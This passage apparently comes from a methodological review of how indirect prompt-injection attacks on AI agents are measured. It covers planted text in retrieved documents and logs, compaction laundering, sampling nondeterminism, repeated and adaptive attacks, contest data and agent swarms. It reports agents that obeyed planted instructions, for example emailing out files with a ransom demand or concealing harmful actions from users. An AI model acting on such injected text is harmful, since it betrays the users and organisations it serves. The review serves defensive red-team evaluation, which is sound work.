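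An attack on agents' long-term memory gave the opposite result. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the injection succeeded 73.3% of the time when the instruction was at the top of the outside source and 59.6% when it was at the bottom. The best position for getting an instruction saved may differ from the best position for getting an agent to act on it at once. *DenialRAG*, which used planted facts and only five passages, shows no steady trend from first position to last.

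Evidence is mixed on whether it matters when an agent reads the injected instruction. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports more successes when the agent met the instruction earlier in its task. Guo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of reading four sources, in 1,440 tests, and found little difference. None of these experiments supports a general rule that one position is safe, and a red team that always plants text in the same place may miss more vulnerable positions.

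### Longer contexts and truncation

To separate the effect of length from that of position, Liu and colleagues kept the paper-review task and varied how much of the paper the model received. With no defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the model saw only the abstract and 93% when two more sections were added, so the extra genuine text did not weaken it. Guo and colleagues likewise found only a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for compliance to fall as files got longer. Competing documents do reduce the attack's success, presumably because they offer a genuine answer that contradicts the planted false one, while extra pages of a paper don't contradict the planted instruction.

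Length weakened some defences. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack never succeeded with the abstract alone and succeeded 2% of the time with two more sections. Liu and colleagues report 78% for the full paper, but that figure, like the others in its row, equals the average over all four tasks in their main results, where the rate for paper review alone is 100%. The defence failed on long documents at either rate, but the comparison across lengths isn't controlled because the full-paper row mixes tasks.

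*MINE* (2026) uses a stricter design to study context length. It expands the short contexts of 694 questions to about 4,000 words each, keeping the sentence that contains the answer. It then tests each defence on both the short and long versions, so differences between questions can't explain a change in the result.

If the retrieved text exceeds the context window, the system has to cut some of it. Cutting the lowest-ranked passages removes a planted passage that ranked low, but leaves one that ranked high with fewer competitors. A cut in the middle of a passage can also separate an instruction from its explanation. *ToxicRAG* mentions truncation as a possible reason success changes at large retrieval depths. Because of truncation, a developer may set a depth of 20 when the model never sees more than 12 passages, so a red team should record the text that reached the model.

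### Summaries of long histories

Agents that work for hours fill their context with their own history, so many compact it by replacing the older text with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents have a language model write the summary, though some first try steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs.

Compaction can stop an attack if the summary omits the planted text, but it can also help the attacker if the summary omits constraints that the user set earlier. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how summaries drop such constraints. If an employee has told an assistant not to send files outside the company and the summary omits this, the assistant is more likely to follow a planted instruction to send one. A summary can also omit where a statement came from.

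*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding agents that compact, or summarise, their conversations. In 87–100% of tests on five of them, planted text came through compaction as though the user had written it. This never happened in the other four, although the text often remained in the summary with its source attached. The difference came from how each program prepared the conversation for summarising, not from the language model.

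Agents did not always act on a planted instruction that survived compaction. They carried it out nearly every time after short conversations, but only about 20–40% of the time when the context window was full. Dabirsiaghi, who works for the software company Pixee, ran most of these tests on staged conversations with a simple agent that had no approval step or other safeguard. In a live test of one real product, the attack succeeded in about half of the sessions, and the agent never took the action in matching sessions without the planted text.

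A red team that triggers compaction after a few messages to save time would overestimate the success rate for the long sessions in which compaction normally happens. If the agent also keeps long-term memory, ending the test when the conversation ends can underestimate the success rate. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports that, in several settings, a saved instruction still had a high success rate after five harmless interactions.

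## Experiments on whether the model obeys what it reads

Planted text that reaches the model's input may still have no effect. The compliance rate depends on the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the attacker's goal. Even with these fixed, the model may obey on one run and not on the next.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, gave open models the role of a company's customer-service agent and attacked them with instructions to abandon it. The models obeyed some of these prompts on some runs and refused them on others. On those prompts, one model, Qwen3-4B, refused 57% of the time. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with an average from runs where it had refused. Doing this two-thirds of the way through the model's layers raised refusals to 93%, but doing it in the first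 16 of the 36 layers changed little.

A separate classifier could use the model's internal state at any layer to distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy. A model can therefore obey an instruction even when its internal state contains the information needed to identify that instruction as an attack. Most of these attacks were in the user's own message. On 600 prompts with the instruction in retrieved text, the replacement reversed 43% of the runs in which the model had obeyed, but so did random noise of the same size.

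### Temperature

Sampling is the most familiar reason for different results from the same input. Suppose the helpdesk's answer to each of two questions depends on a single choice between the genuine form and the attacker's. If the attacker's form has probability $p$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

The table shows a question with $p=10\%$ and another with $p=90\%$. The last two columns average over both questions.

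| Temperature | Question with p = 10% | Question with p = 90% | Average, one run | Average, at least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 99% | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 97% |

Raising the temperature leaves the average success rate of a single run unchanged but greatly helps an attacker who can try ten times. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaking. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. The chance of success fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and 49 tries are often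 enough for a small chance to produce at least one success.

Wen and colleagues, like De Stefano and colleagues, found that the average rate of obedience changed little with temperature. Qwen3-4B obeyed on 86 prompts at temperature 0.3, 87 at 0.7 and 95 at 1.3.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

The earlier claims-form example assumed that a system at temperature 0 always chooses the same token for the same input. This isn't quite true on a shared server, where the order in which numbers are added can vary. Computers round results, so the order can affect the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, so a change in the order slightly changes its token scores and can swap the top two tokens if their scores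 are almost equal.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compare two runs of the same question on different configurations. In one, the model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In the other, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", which put "have" slightly ahead. Everything the model wrote after that word could then differ too.

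Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025, argues that a language model's results vary between identical requests mainly because the server's workload varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Someone who sends the same question twice can't control how many other people are using the server, so to them the result varies at random. Many accounts instead blame the order in which a graphics processor's parallel calculations happen to finish. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because the calculations normally give identical results if the server repeats exactly the same work.

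He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When He switched to calculations whose order doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows generation, though. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-independent versions, so a provider has a reason to accept the variation.

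Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem because a seed controls the random draw but not the numerical calculation (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of answers and found that differences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions.

Small numerical differences matter more in long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation on these problems almost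 disappeared.

This noise also affects systems that sample at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities changed with the other requests in the batch. The changes were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Server load is therefore unlikely to matter when the attacker's form has almost no chance of appearing in an answer, but it can decide the result at temperature 0 when the two forms are almost equally likely.

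None of these experiments involved prompt injection. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) provides some evidence on it from a simulated robot that reads text on objects and asks a language model where to go. Dorzhiev tested three malicious texts on each of five models, with 100 runs per combination at temperature 0. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the attack succeeded either every time or never. In the other, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded in 61 of 100 runs (95% interval 51–71%). A team that ran that combination only five times would have about an 8% chance of seeing five successes, and might then conclude that the attack always works.

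The reason for the 61% rate is uncertain. Dorzhiev attributes the variation to the hosted service in one passage and to random selection among disguised versions of the attack in another. The wording in this test was fixed, so the hosted service seems more likely. However, runs in which the robot didn't respond in time also counted as failures, and these may account for some of the 39 failures.

For a red team, repeated runs at temperature 0 will often add little, but a single run may not represent the rest. If users will run the product at a higher temperature, the team should test it at that temperature too. Nguyen and colleagues similarly treat fully deterministic output in jailbreak tests as a useful control, but one that hides the variation of normal use.

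### *The Blind Sentinel*

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* (2026) measures retrieval and compliance separately in a security-log summariser, a tool that condenses thousands of records into a short summary for an analyst. Attackers can write to the logs because the organisation's systems record the requests they send. The planted log entry was designed to make the summary refer the analyst to an email address that the attacker controls. The project published the report in an online newsletter, without peer review.

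The project tested five small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. It planted one plain malicious entry, one malicious entry disguised in security language, or several malicious entries in collections of 10, 50 and 100 logs. These nine conditions and five models gave 45 combinations and 2,250 runs, an average of 50 per combination. The attack succeeded in 362 runs, or 16.1%.

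| Logs in the collection | One plain entry | One disguised entry | Repeated entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0%, never retrieved | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0%, never retrieved | 0% | 1.2% |

The zeros have different causes. With 50 logs and a plain entry, or 100 logs and a disguised one, the search returned the entry on every run and no model obeyed it. With 50 logs and a disguised entry, or 100 logs and a plain one, the entry never reached the model, so those 500 runs did not test compliance.

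In the first version of the experiment, the project recorded only whether the attack succeeded, so all four of these conditions would have looked the same. In the second version, the project also recorded whether the search returned the planted entry, and calculated compliance only from the runs where it did. Leaving out the 500 runs without retrieval raises the overall compliance rate to at least 362 out of 1,750, or 21%.

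Retrieval doesn't explain the low success rate with 100 logs and repeated entries, because the planted text also reached the model every time in that setup. It also doesn't explain why repeating the entries with 10 logs reduced the attack's success from 60.4% to 13.6%. The project suggests that the models may have taken the repeated entries for noise, but it didn't test this. The result still shows that a team can't assume several planted documents will work at least as well as one.

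The averages also combine models that obeyed at very different rates. With 10 logs and a plain entry, Qwen obeyed in every run and Mistral in 90%, which leaves an average of about 37% for the other three. Across all nine conditions, the rates were 26.4% for Qwen, 26.0% for Mistral, 13.8% for Llama, 11.8% for Gemma and 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini.

The experiment's main weakness is that all these runs used the same system prompt and the same analyst query, a request to summarise certain security anomalies from the last 24 hours. In the conditions for which the project discusses retrieval, the search returned the planted text either every time or never, as one would expect when the query and collection stay the same. This means that 250 runs in one condition amount to a single observation of the search. The repeats measured how much the models' answers varied, but not how the result varies between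 queries.

For example, 0 successes in 250 runs has a 95% interval of 0% to about 1.5%. That interval applies only to repeats of this query on these logs with this mix of models. An analyst who asks about failed logins might retrieve different entries and get a much higher success rate, or a lower one. The project chose a query close in meaning to the planted text, which is realistic for some investigations but favours the attacker.

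The retrieval results seem to depend heavily on the particular logs. The search never returned the disguised entry from 50 logs but always returned it from 100. Adding logs can push a planted entry down the ranking but can't normally move it up, so the two collections probably differed in more than size, for instance in which logs they contained or how the system cut them into passages. The figures are therefore weak evidence that larger collections are safer in general, and the project warns against relying on volume as a defence.

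The report also omits the temperature. The models ran on Ollama, a program for running models on a local computer, and Nguyen and colleagues give its documented default as 0.8. If the project kept that default, sampling would account for most of the variation between repeats. The system prompt contained no warning about instructions inside logs, so the results apply to a summariser without that simple defence.

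### Resistance or incapacity

Phi-3 Mini's 2.4%, apparently the safest result in *The Blind Sentinel*, may not be evidence of resistance. The project points out that a model can have a low rate because it is poor at following instructions or reading noisy text. Those weaknesses also make the model less useful to the analyst, so replacing it with a more capable one might improve the summaries but also make the attack succeed more often.

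A model shows resistance if it is able to carry out the planted instruction but keeps to the user's task. Ignoring the few runs in which a model does what the attacker wants by accident, the compliance rate is a product:

$$P(\text{obeys})=P(\text{able})\times P(\text{obeys}\mid\text{able})$$

A low value on the left can come from either factor. One way to separate them is to have a legitimate user ask for the same action. Suppose two helpdesk models each follow a planted instruction to send an email in 5% of runs. When an employee asks for the same email directly, model A sends it correctly in 95% of runs and model B in 10%. Model A therefore follows the planted instruction about one-twentieth as often as the employee's request, and model B half as often. Model B's low rate comes mostly from its difficulty with sending emails, so an upgrade that fixes this could make the injection succeed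 more often.

For a broader check, the team can test ordinary task performance by running the system on the same questions with nothing planted and counting correct answers. A low compliance rate is no reason to choose a model that also rarely gives a useful summary. This test can still miss a specific inability, since a model that writes good summaries may be bad at calling tools, so it's best to use both tests when the attack needs an action.

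In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, a language-model judge counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as compromised in 8.4% of attacks and GPT-4o-mini in 33.8%. Without an attack, the same kind of judge rated their task performance at 75.0% and 77.5%, respectively. The two models were about equally good at the ordinary tasks, so Haiku's lower compromise rate is unlikely to be due to general weakness.

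But Haiku's task performance fell to 52.6% under attack, a larger drop than GPT-4o-mini's fall to 62.6%. Many attacks that missed the attacker's goal must still have stopped Haiku from finishing the user's task. Haiku may have detected the injection and abandoned the task, or the injection may have disrupted its work. These averages don't distinguish the two. Performance scores also depend on how the work is checked. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's work with executable tests instead of a language model, its performance without an attack was only 37.5%.

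Recording how each attack fails is more informative than recording only that it failed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) does this for 14,560 runs of an agent program. According to one of its two judges, the attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs and partly succeeded in another 2.0%. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In a further 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but the run met neither standard of success. The refusals are good evidence of resistance. The 21.6% could include runs in which the model ignored the instruction, misunderstood it, or tried to follow it and failed, so a team would have to read some of those runs to find out.

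More capable models don't consistently obey injected instructions more or less often than weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that model family and training methods mattered more than capability. In Dorzhiev's tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters obeyed all three malicious texts every time, while one with 8 billion always obeyed two of them and never obeyed the third. Which of two models obeys more often can also depend on the attack, as it did for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the mailbox experiments.

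### Reasoning effort, the system prompt and the attacker's text

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose how much. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open models generally became more robust to prompt injection as they used more reasoning tokens. The paper attributes this mainly to its prompts, which told the models not to follow any other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply such a rule. It is less clear that reasoning would help a system like the log summariser, whose prompt contained no such rule. A test of reasoning effort should therefore run each setting with and without the rule, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rule.

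Small comparisons of reasoning modes can easily mislead. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) tested a model from the Indian company Sarvam at temperature 0. The attack succeeded in 4 of 23 runs with reasoning and 7 of 24 without. It succeeded much less often with reasoning in the pilot (1 of 11 against 5 of 12), but slightly more often in the follow-up (3 of 12 against 2 of 12). These numbers are compatible with reasoning having no effect. The paper's scoring method is more useful than its comparison because it counts answers that match neither the attacker's target nor the correct answer separately.

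Compliance also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to produce industrial records, such as customs classifications and hazard labels for chemicals. The attack succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Average success rates for the six tasks ranged only from 59.0% to 70.4%. Injections meant to falsify the record succeeded 74–97% of the time, depending on the task, while those meant to break its format or extract data succeeded 61–71% of the time. A red team that tested only data theft would have underestimated the risk of false records.

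The rates above all come from injections that researchers wrote for their tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead collected more than 15,000 injections that other people had put on public websites, and tested examples on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. Across 5,200 trials, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept structural cues from the original page, the rates were 0.2–1.1%. Developers may therefore be able to lower compliance by changing how they convert pages for the model.

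These low rates were measured on mass-produced injections, so they are best read as estimates for careless attackers. They don't show that a targeted attack would usually fail. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and many were attempts by site owners to disrupt or identify automated visitors. The people who wrote them didn't know which model would read them or what its user would ask. Someone attacking a particular helpdesk can study the product and write for the questions its staff are likely to ask.

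## Studies of repeated and adaptive attempts

An attacker who studies a particular helpdesk can also try more than once, resending the same text or adapting it after each failure.

### Repeating an attack unchanged

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested repeated attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent does office, travel and banking tasks with simulated tools and encounters malicious instructions in the data it reads. The test has no search step that ranks documents, so the results are compliance rates.

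CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025, updated December 2025) gives results for five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

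If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the chances must have differed from case to case. For example, both averages fit a mixture in which the attack never works in 20% of cases and works 71% of the time in the rest. The success rate would then reach 78% after three attempts and rise only two more points over the other 22. CAISI gives averages only for 1 and 25 attempts, so it is unknown how quickly the rate actually rose. It did find large differences between the tasks, with the agent often running a malicious script but seldom completing the theft of files.

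An attacker who resends one text probably gains less than one who varies it. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a summarising task that contained an instruction to call a tool. The best of six styles of attack worked in 12 of 24 runs. From these counts they calculated that at least one of ten attempts in that style would succeed 99.6% of the time if the attacker kept changing the prompt, but 93.6% of the time (95% interval 82–99%) if the attacker resent a single prompt. Resending does worse because the attacker may have picked one of the less effective prompts. The size of the difference is uncertain, because they sampled each prompt only twice and never ran a series of ten.

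Switching between styles at random can raise or lower the success rate. On the same model without defences, an attacker who picks a random style each time reaches 84% after ten attempts, against nearly 100% for one who knows the best style, because the other five work much less often. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 tasks, with a prompt that included a warning about injected instructions. The best single style rose only from 77% after one attempt to 85% after ten, probably because it kept failing on the same tasks, about two of the 13. Random switching reached 89%, since another style sometimes worked where the best one didn't. The intervals overlap widely, and 13 tasks are too few to settle which approach is better.

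### Changing the attack after failures

CAISI also measured how much an attacker gains by preparing for a particular model. Its red team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on the same Claude model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks it had set aside. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The gain can't come from fitting the attacks' wording to the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

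The 81% is the success rate of a finished attack. It doesn't include failed attempts made while developing the attack, and CAISI doesn't say how many there were. A defender therefore learns that a strong attack on this model existed, but not whether a competent attacker would need twenty or two thousand attempts to find it.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite an injection after each failure, based on a record of whether the agent had partly obeyed, refused or ignored the text. The study tested four models on 510 AgentDojo cases. Rewriting raised the success rate most on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 32.9% with fixed attacks to 47.8%, and least on GLM-5.1, from 11.6% to 17.5%. As in CAISI's experiments, the injected text went directly into data the agent would read.

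The starting text mattered as much as the rewriting. On 120 cases from another test suite, the original injections never worked on Qwen3.5-27B. Rewriting them raised the success rate to 18%, starting from better templates without rewriting raised it to 24%, and doing both raised it to 67%. However, the rewriting attacker gets several attempts, while the fixed one gets only one. The experiment includes no attacker that resends the same text as many times, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

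Rewriting the attacks didn't help against every defence. When a filter limited the agent's tools, fixed and rewritten attacks both succeeded in 0.4% of cases (2 of 510). But Chen and colleagues appear to have refined the texts without the filter and then tested them with it, so an attacker who refined the texts against the filter might do better.

### How many attempts people needed

For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which people wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. After each one, the contest website showed which steps had succeeded, but not the assistant's answer.

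Two of the contest's four levels include retrieval. At levels 1 and 2, the user asks for a summary of the latest emails, and the attacker's email is always among them. At levels 3 and 4, the user asks about a subject the contestants know in advance, and a search returns the ten most relevant emails. Level 4 also requires the assistant to find a confidential figure in another email and send it.

Most submissions failed after retrieval. In the first phase, contestants made about 371,000 submissions, and 362,000 of the emails (98%) reached the model. The defences failed to detect 180,000 of these, but the assistant called its email tool in 7,200 cases and sent the right content to the right address in about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions. The search alone had a retrieval rate below 98%, because that figure includes levels 1 and 2, where retrieval was automatic. The roughly 9,000 emails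 that were not retrieved must therefore all come from levels 3 and 4.

Contestants also had to choose between hiding an instruction and making it effective. Of the emails that a defence detected, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those it missed. Multiplying a detector's miss rate by the compliance rate for all emails would therefore overestimate the end-to-end success rate.

Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the submissions each team made before it first got past a defence, leaving out teams that never did. The table shows the means for the first phase, with standard deviations in brackets. The text classifier examines only the email's wording. TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal state after the model reads the email, and the third defence uses a separate language model to flag injections.

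| Level | Text classifier | TaskTracker | Language-model detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no search | 157 (669) | 224 (790) | 677 (1,140) |
| 2, no search | 49 (214) | 129 (339) | 225 (405) |
| 3, search | 46 (99) | 86 (185) | 518 (957) |
| 4, search | 55 (74) | 165 (310) | 535 (960) |
| All levels | 89 (426) | 159 (519) | 506 (948) |

If every team had the same small chance of success on every attempt, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, but for the text classifier it is almost five times the mean. Presumably a few teams made thousands of attempts while most needed far fewer than the mean of 89. Teams could also work out an attack at one level and reuse it at the others, which may be why level 1, with only two emails, has the highest means.

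### Teams that never succeeded

The means also leave out every team that gave up, however many attempts it made. This biases them downwards, usually more so for a stronger defence, because it defeats more of the slower teams. At level 4, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, but only 32% got past the language-model detector, so the roughly sixfold difference between 89 and 506 probably understates the real gap.

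A survival curve includes the unsuccessful teams. It estimates the share of teams that would still be without a success after each number of attempts. Suppose ten teams attack the helpdesk. Four succeed, on attempts 10, 20, 40 and 100, and the others give up after 15, 30, 60, 60, 200 and 200 failures. If $n_j$ teams make attempt $j$ and $s_j$ of them have their first success on it, the estimated share still without a success after $k$ attempts is

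$$S(k)=\prod_{j\le k}\left(1-\frac{s_j}{n_j}\right)$$

The curve falls only when a team succeeds. A team that gives up stays in $n_j$ until its last attempt.

| Attempt | Teams making it | First successes | Estimated share still without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 66% |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 44% |

On the curve, the chance of success is only 34% within 40 attempts and does not pass 50% until attempt 100. The average for the four successful teams, 42.5 attempts, therefore understates how many are usually needed.

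The calculation assumes that the teams that gave up would have done as well as those that continued. Contestants often give up because they're stuck, in which case the true chance of success within 100 attempts is lower than the estimated 56%. If none of the teams that stopped early could have succeeded, the chance would be 40%. The *LLMail-Inject* dataset includes anonymous team numbers and submission times, so other researchers can draw these curves from the real submissions.

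In the second phase, no submission to GPT-4o-mini got past all the improved defences combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several defences at once, so they can't attribute this result to any single one. The second phase also used only the levels without a search. In a check with the contest's settings, the combined defences wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron archive.

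### The 2026 public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants' text went straight into the last piece of data the agent read, so the competition had no retrieval step. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user.

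Participants broke every model at least once, but they made so many attempts that this is compatible with low success rates. A 0.5% success rate over about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 gives about 60 successes. To have even a 5% chance of withstanding that many independent attempts, a model would need a success rate below about 0.025%. At least one success against every model was therefore almost certain, and it doesn't distinguish Opus 4.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants broke more than 1,600 times.

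Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, but participants also chose where to focus their effort, which may explain part of the difference.

The rates also depend on who took part and how they worked. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found a working text and sent a hundred slight variations could add a hundred successes, while one who explored new ideas added mostly failures. Participants could also read the agent's response before deciding whether to request a verdict. They requested one on 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of these succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Both rates are correct, but a reader needs to know which attempts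 each one counts.

A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and without them the measured rates would probably have been lower for the same models. The paper's 95% interval for tool-using agents, 4.68–4.96%, is about as narrow as it would be if the attempts were independent, and it doesn't account for variation in who takes part. A second competition with different participants could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

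The ranking of the models is more dependable than their attack success rates because the website hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking changed little throughout. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises the sharp differences between models, along with the finding that attacks succeeded against all of them.

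After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks. Many failed on the model they had originally worked on, but at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models succeeded again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack, and someone who already has one can expect it to work about half the time or more. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 in the rerun also succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker can develop an attack against a resistant model and use it on a weaker one.

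The paper describes its rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over beginners and experts, so an expert with the same information could succeed more often.

### Swarms of attacking agents

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind replaced the human contestants with language models. Sixteen agents worked together to find a working injection. They shared notes, saw one another's best attempts and could query the target 320 times in all. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, they tried to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. The injected text went directly into a tool's output, without a document search, and the researchers switched off the injection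 defences that operate outside the Gemini models.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every query when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. Subtracting a figure from 100% gives the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within that number of attempts.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted 320 queries |
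|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

If every query had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance would have fallen from 87% after 150 queries to 74% after 320, but it fell to 66%. The same calculation predicts 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8% for 3.7 Flash, close to the measured 10% and 6%. Differences between scenarios normally make success rise more slowly than this calculation predicts, as in CAISI's repetition test. The attacking agents may have offset this by improving as they went, although with 100 scenarios the gap for Argon could also be chance.

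Resistance depended heavily on the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. A developer who tested only with those weaker attackers would have accurately reported no successes, but would have missed a stronger attacker's 13% success rate with the same number of queries.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied whether the attackers could learn from one scenario to the next. They started Argon-powered attackers against Gemini 3.8 Flash with an empty list of strategies. The target resisted 150 queries in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when the attackers could add whatever had worked. When the list grows, the attackers are more experienced in later scenarios, so the average depends on how many scenarios the test contains and possibly on their order.

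These results come from capable attackers in favourable conditions. The agents received a numerical score for near misses, which an outsider attacking a real product wouldn't have. The goals were also harmless actions, such as logging a health reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model ignores instructions in data, separately from whether it recognises something dangerous. A model might refuse harmful requests more often. In a smaller test with Google's external defences left on, a version of the swarm using GLM-5.3 successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The attacker, tasks and budget were all different, so the lower rate doesn't measure how much those defences help.

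The swarm succeeded, but according to Kurakin and colleagues, old attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models. Testing with a fixed collection of attacks can therefore make injection look nearly solved on a model that an adaptive attacker can still compromise.

### Developers' figures by number of attempts

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers in spring 2026 and found success rates for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks.

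Three of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) give comparable pairs of figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers results from an older Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer's graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the newest figures, from July 2026, for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8. The last column of the table shows the rate that the independence formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

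| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

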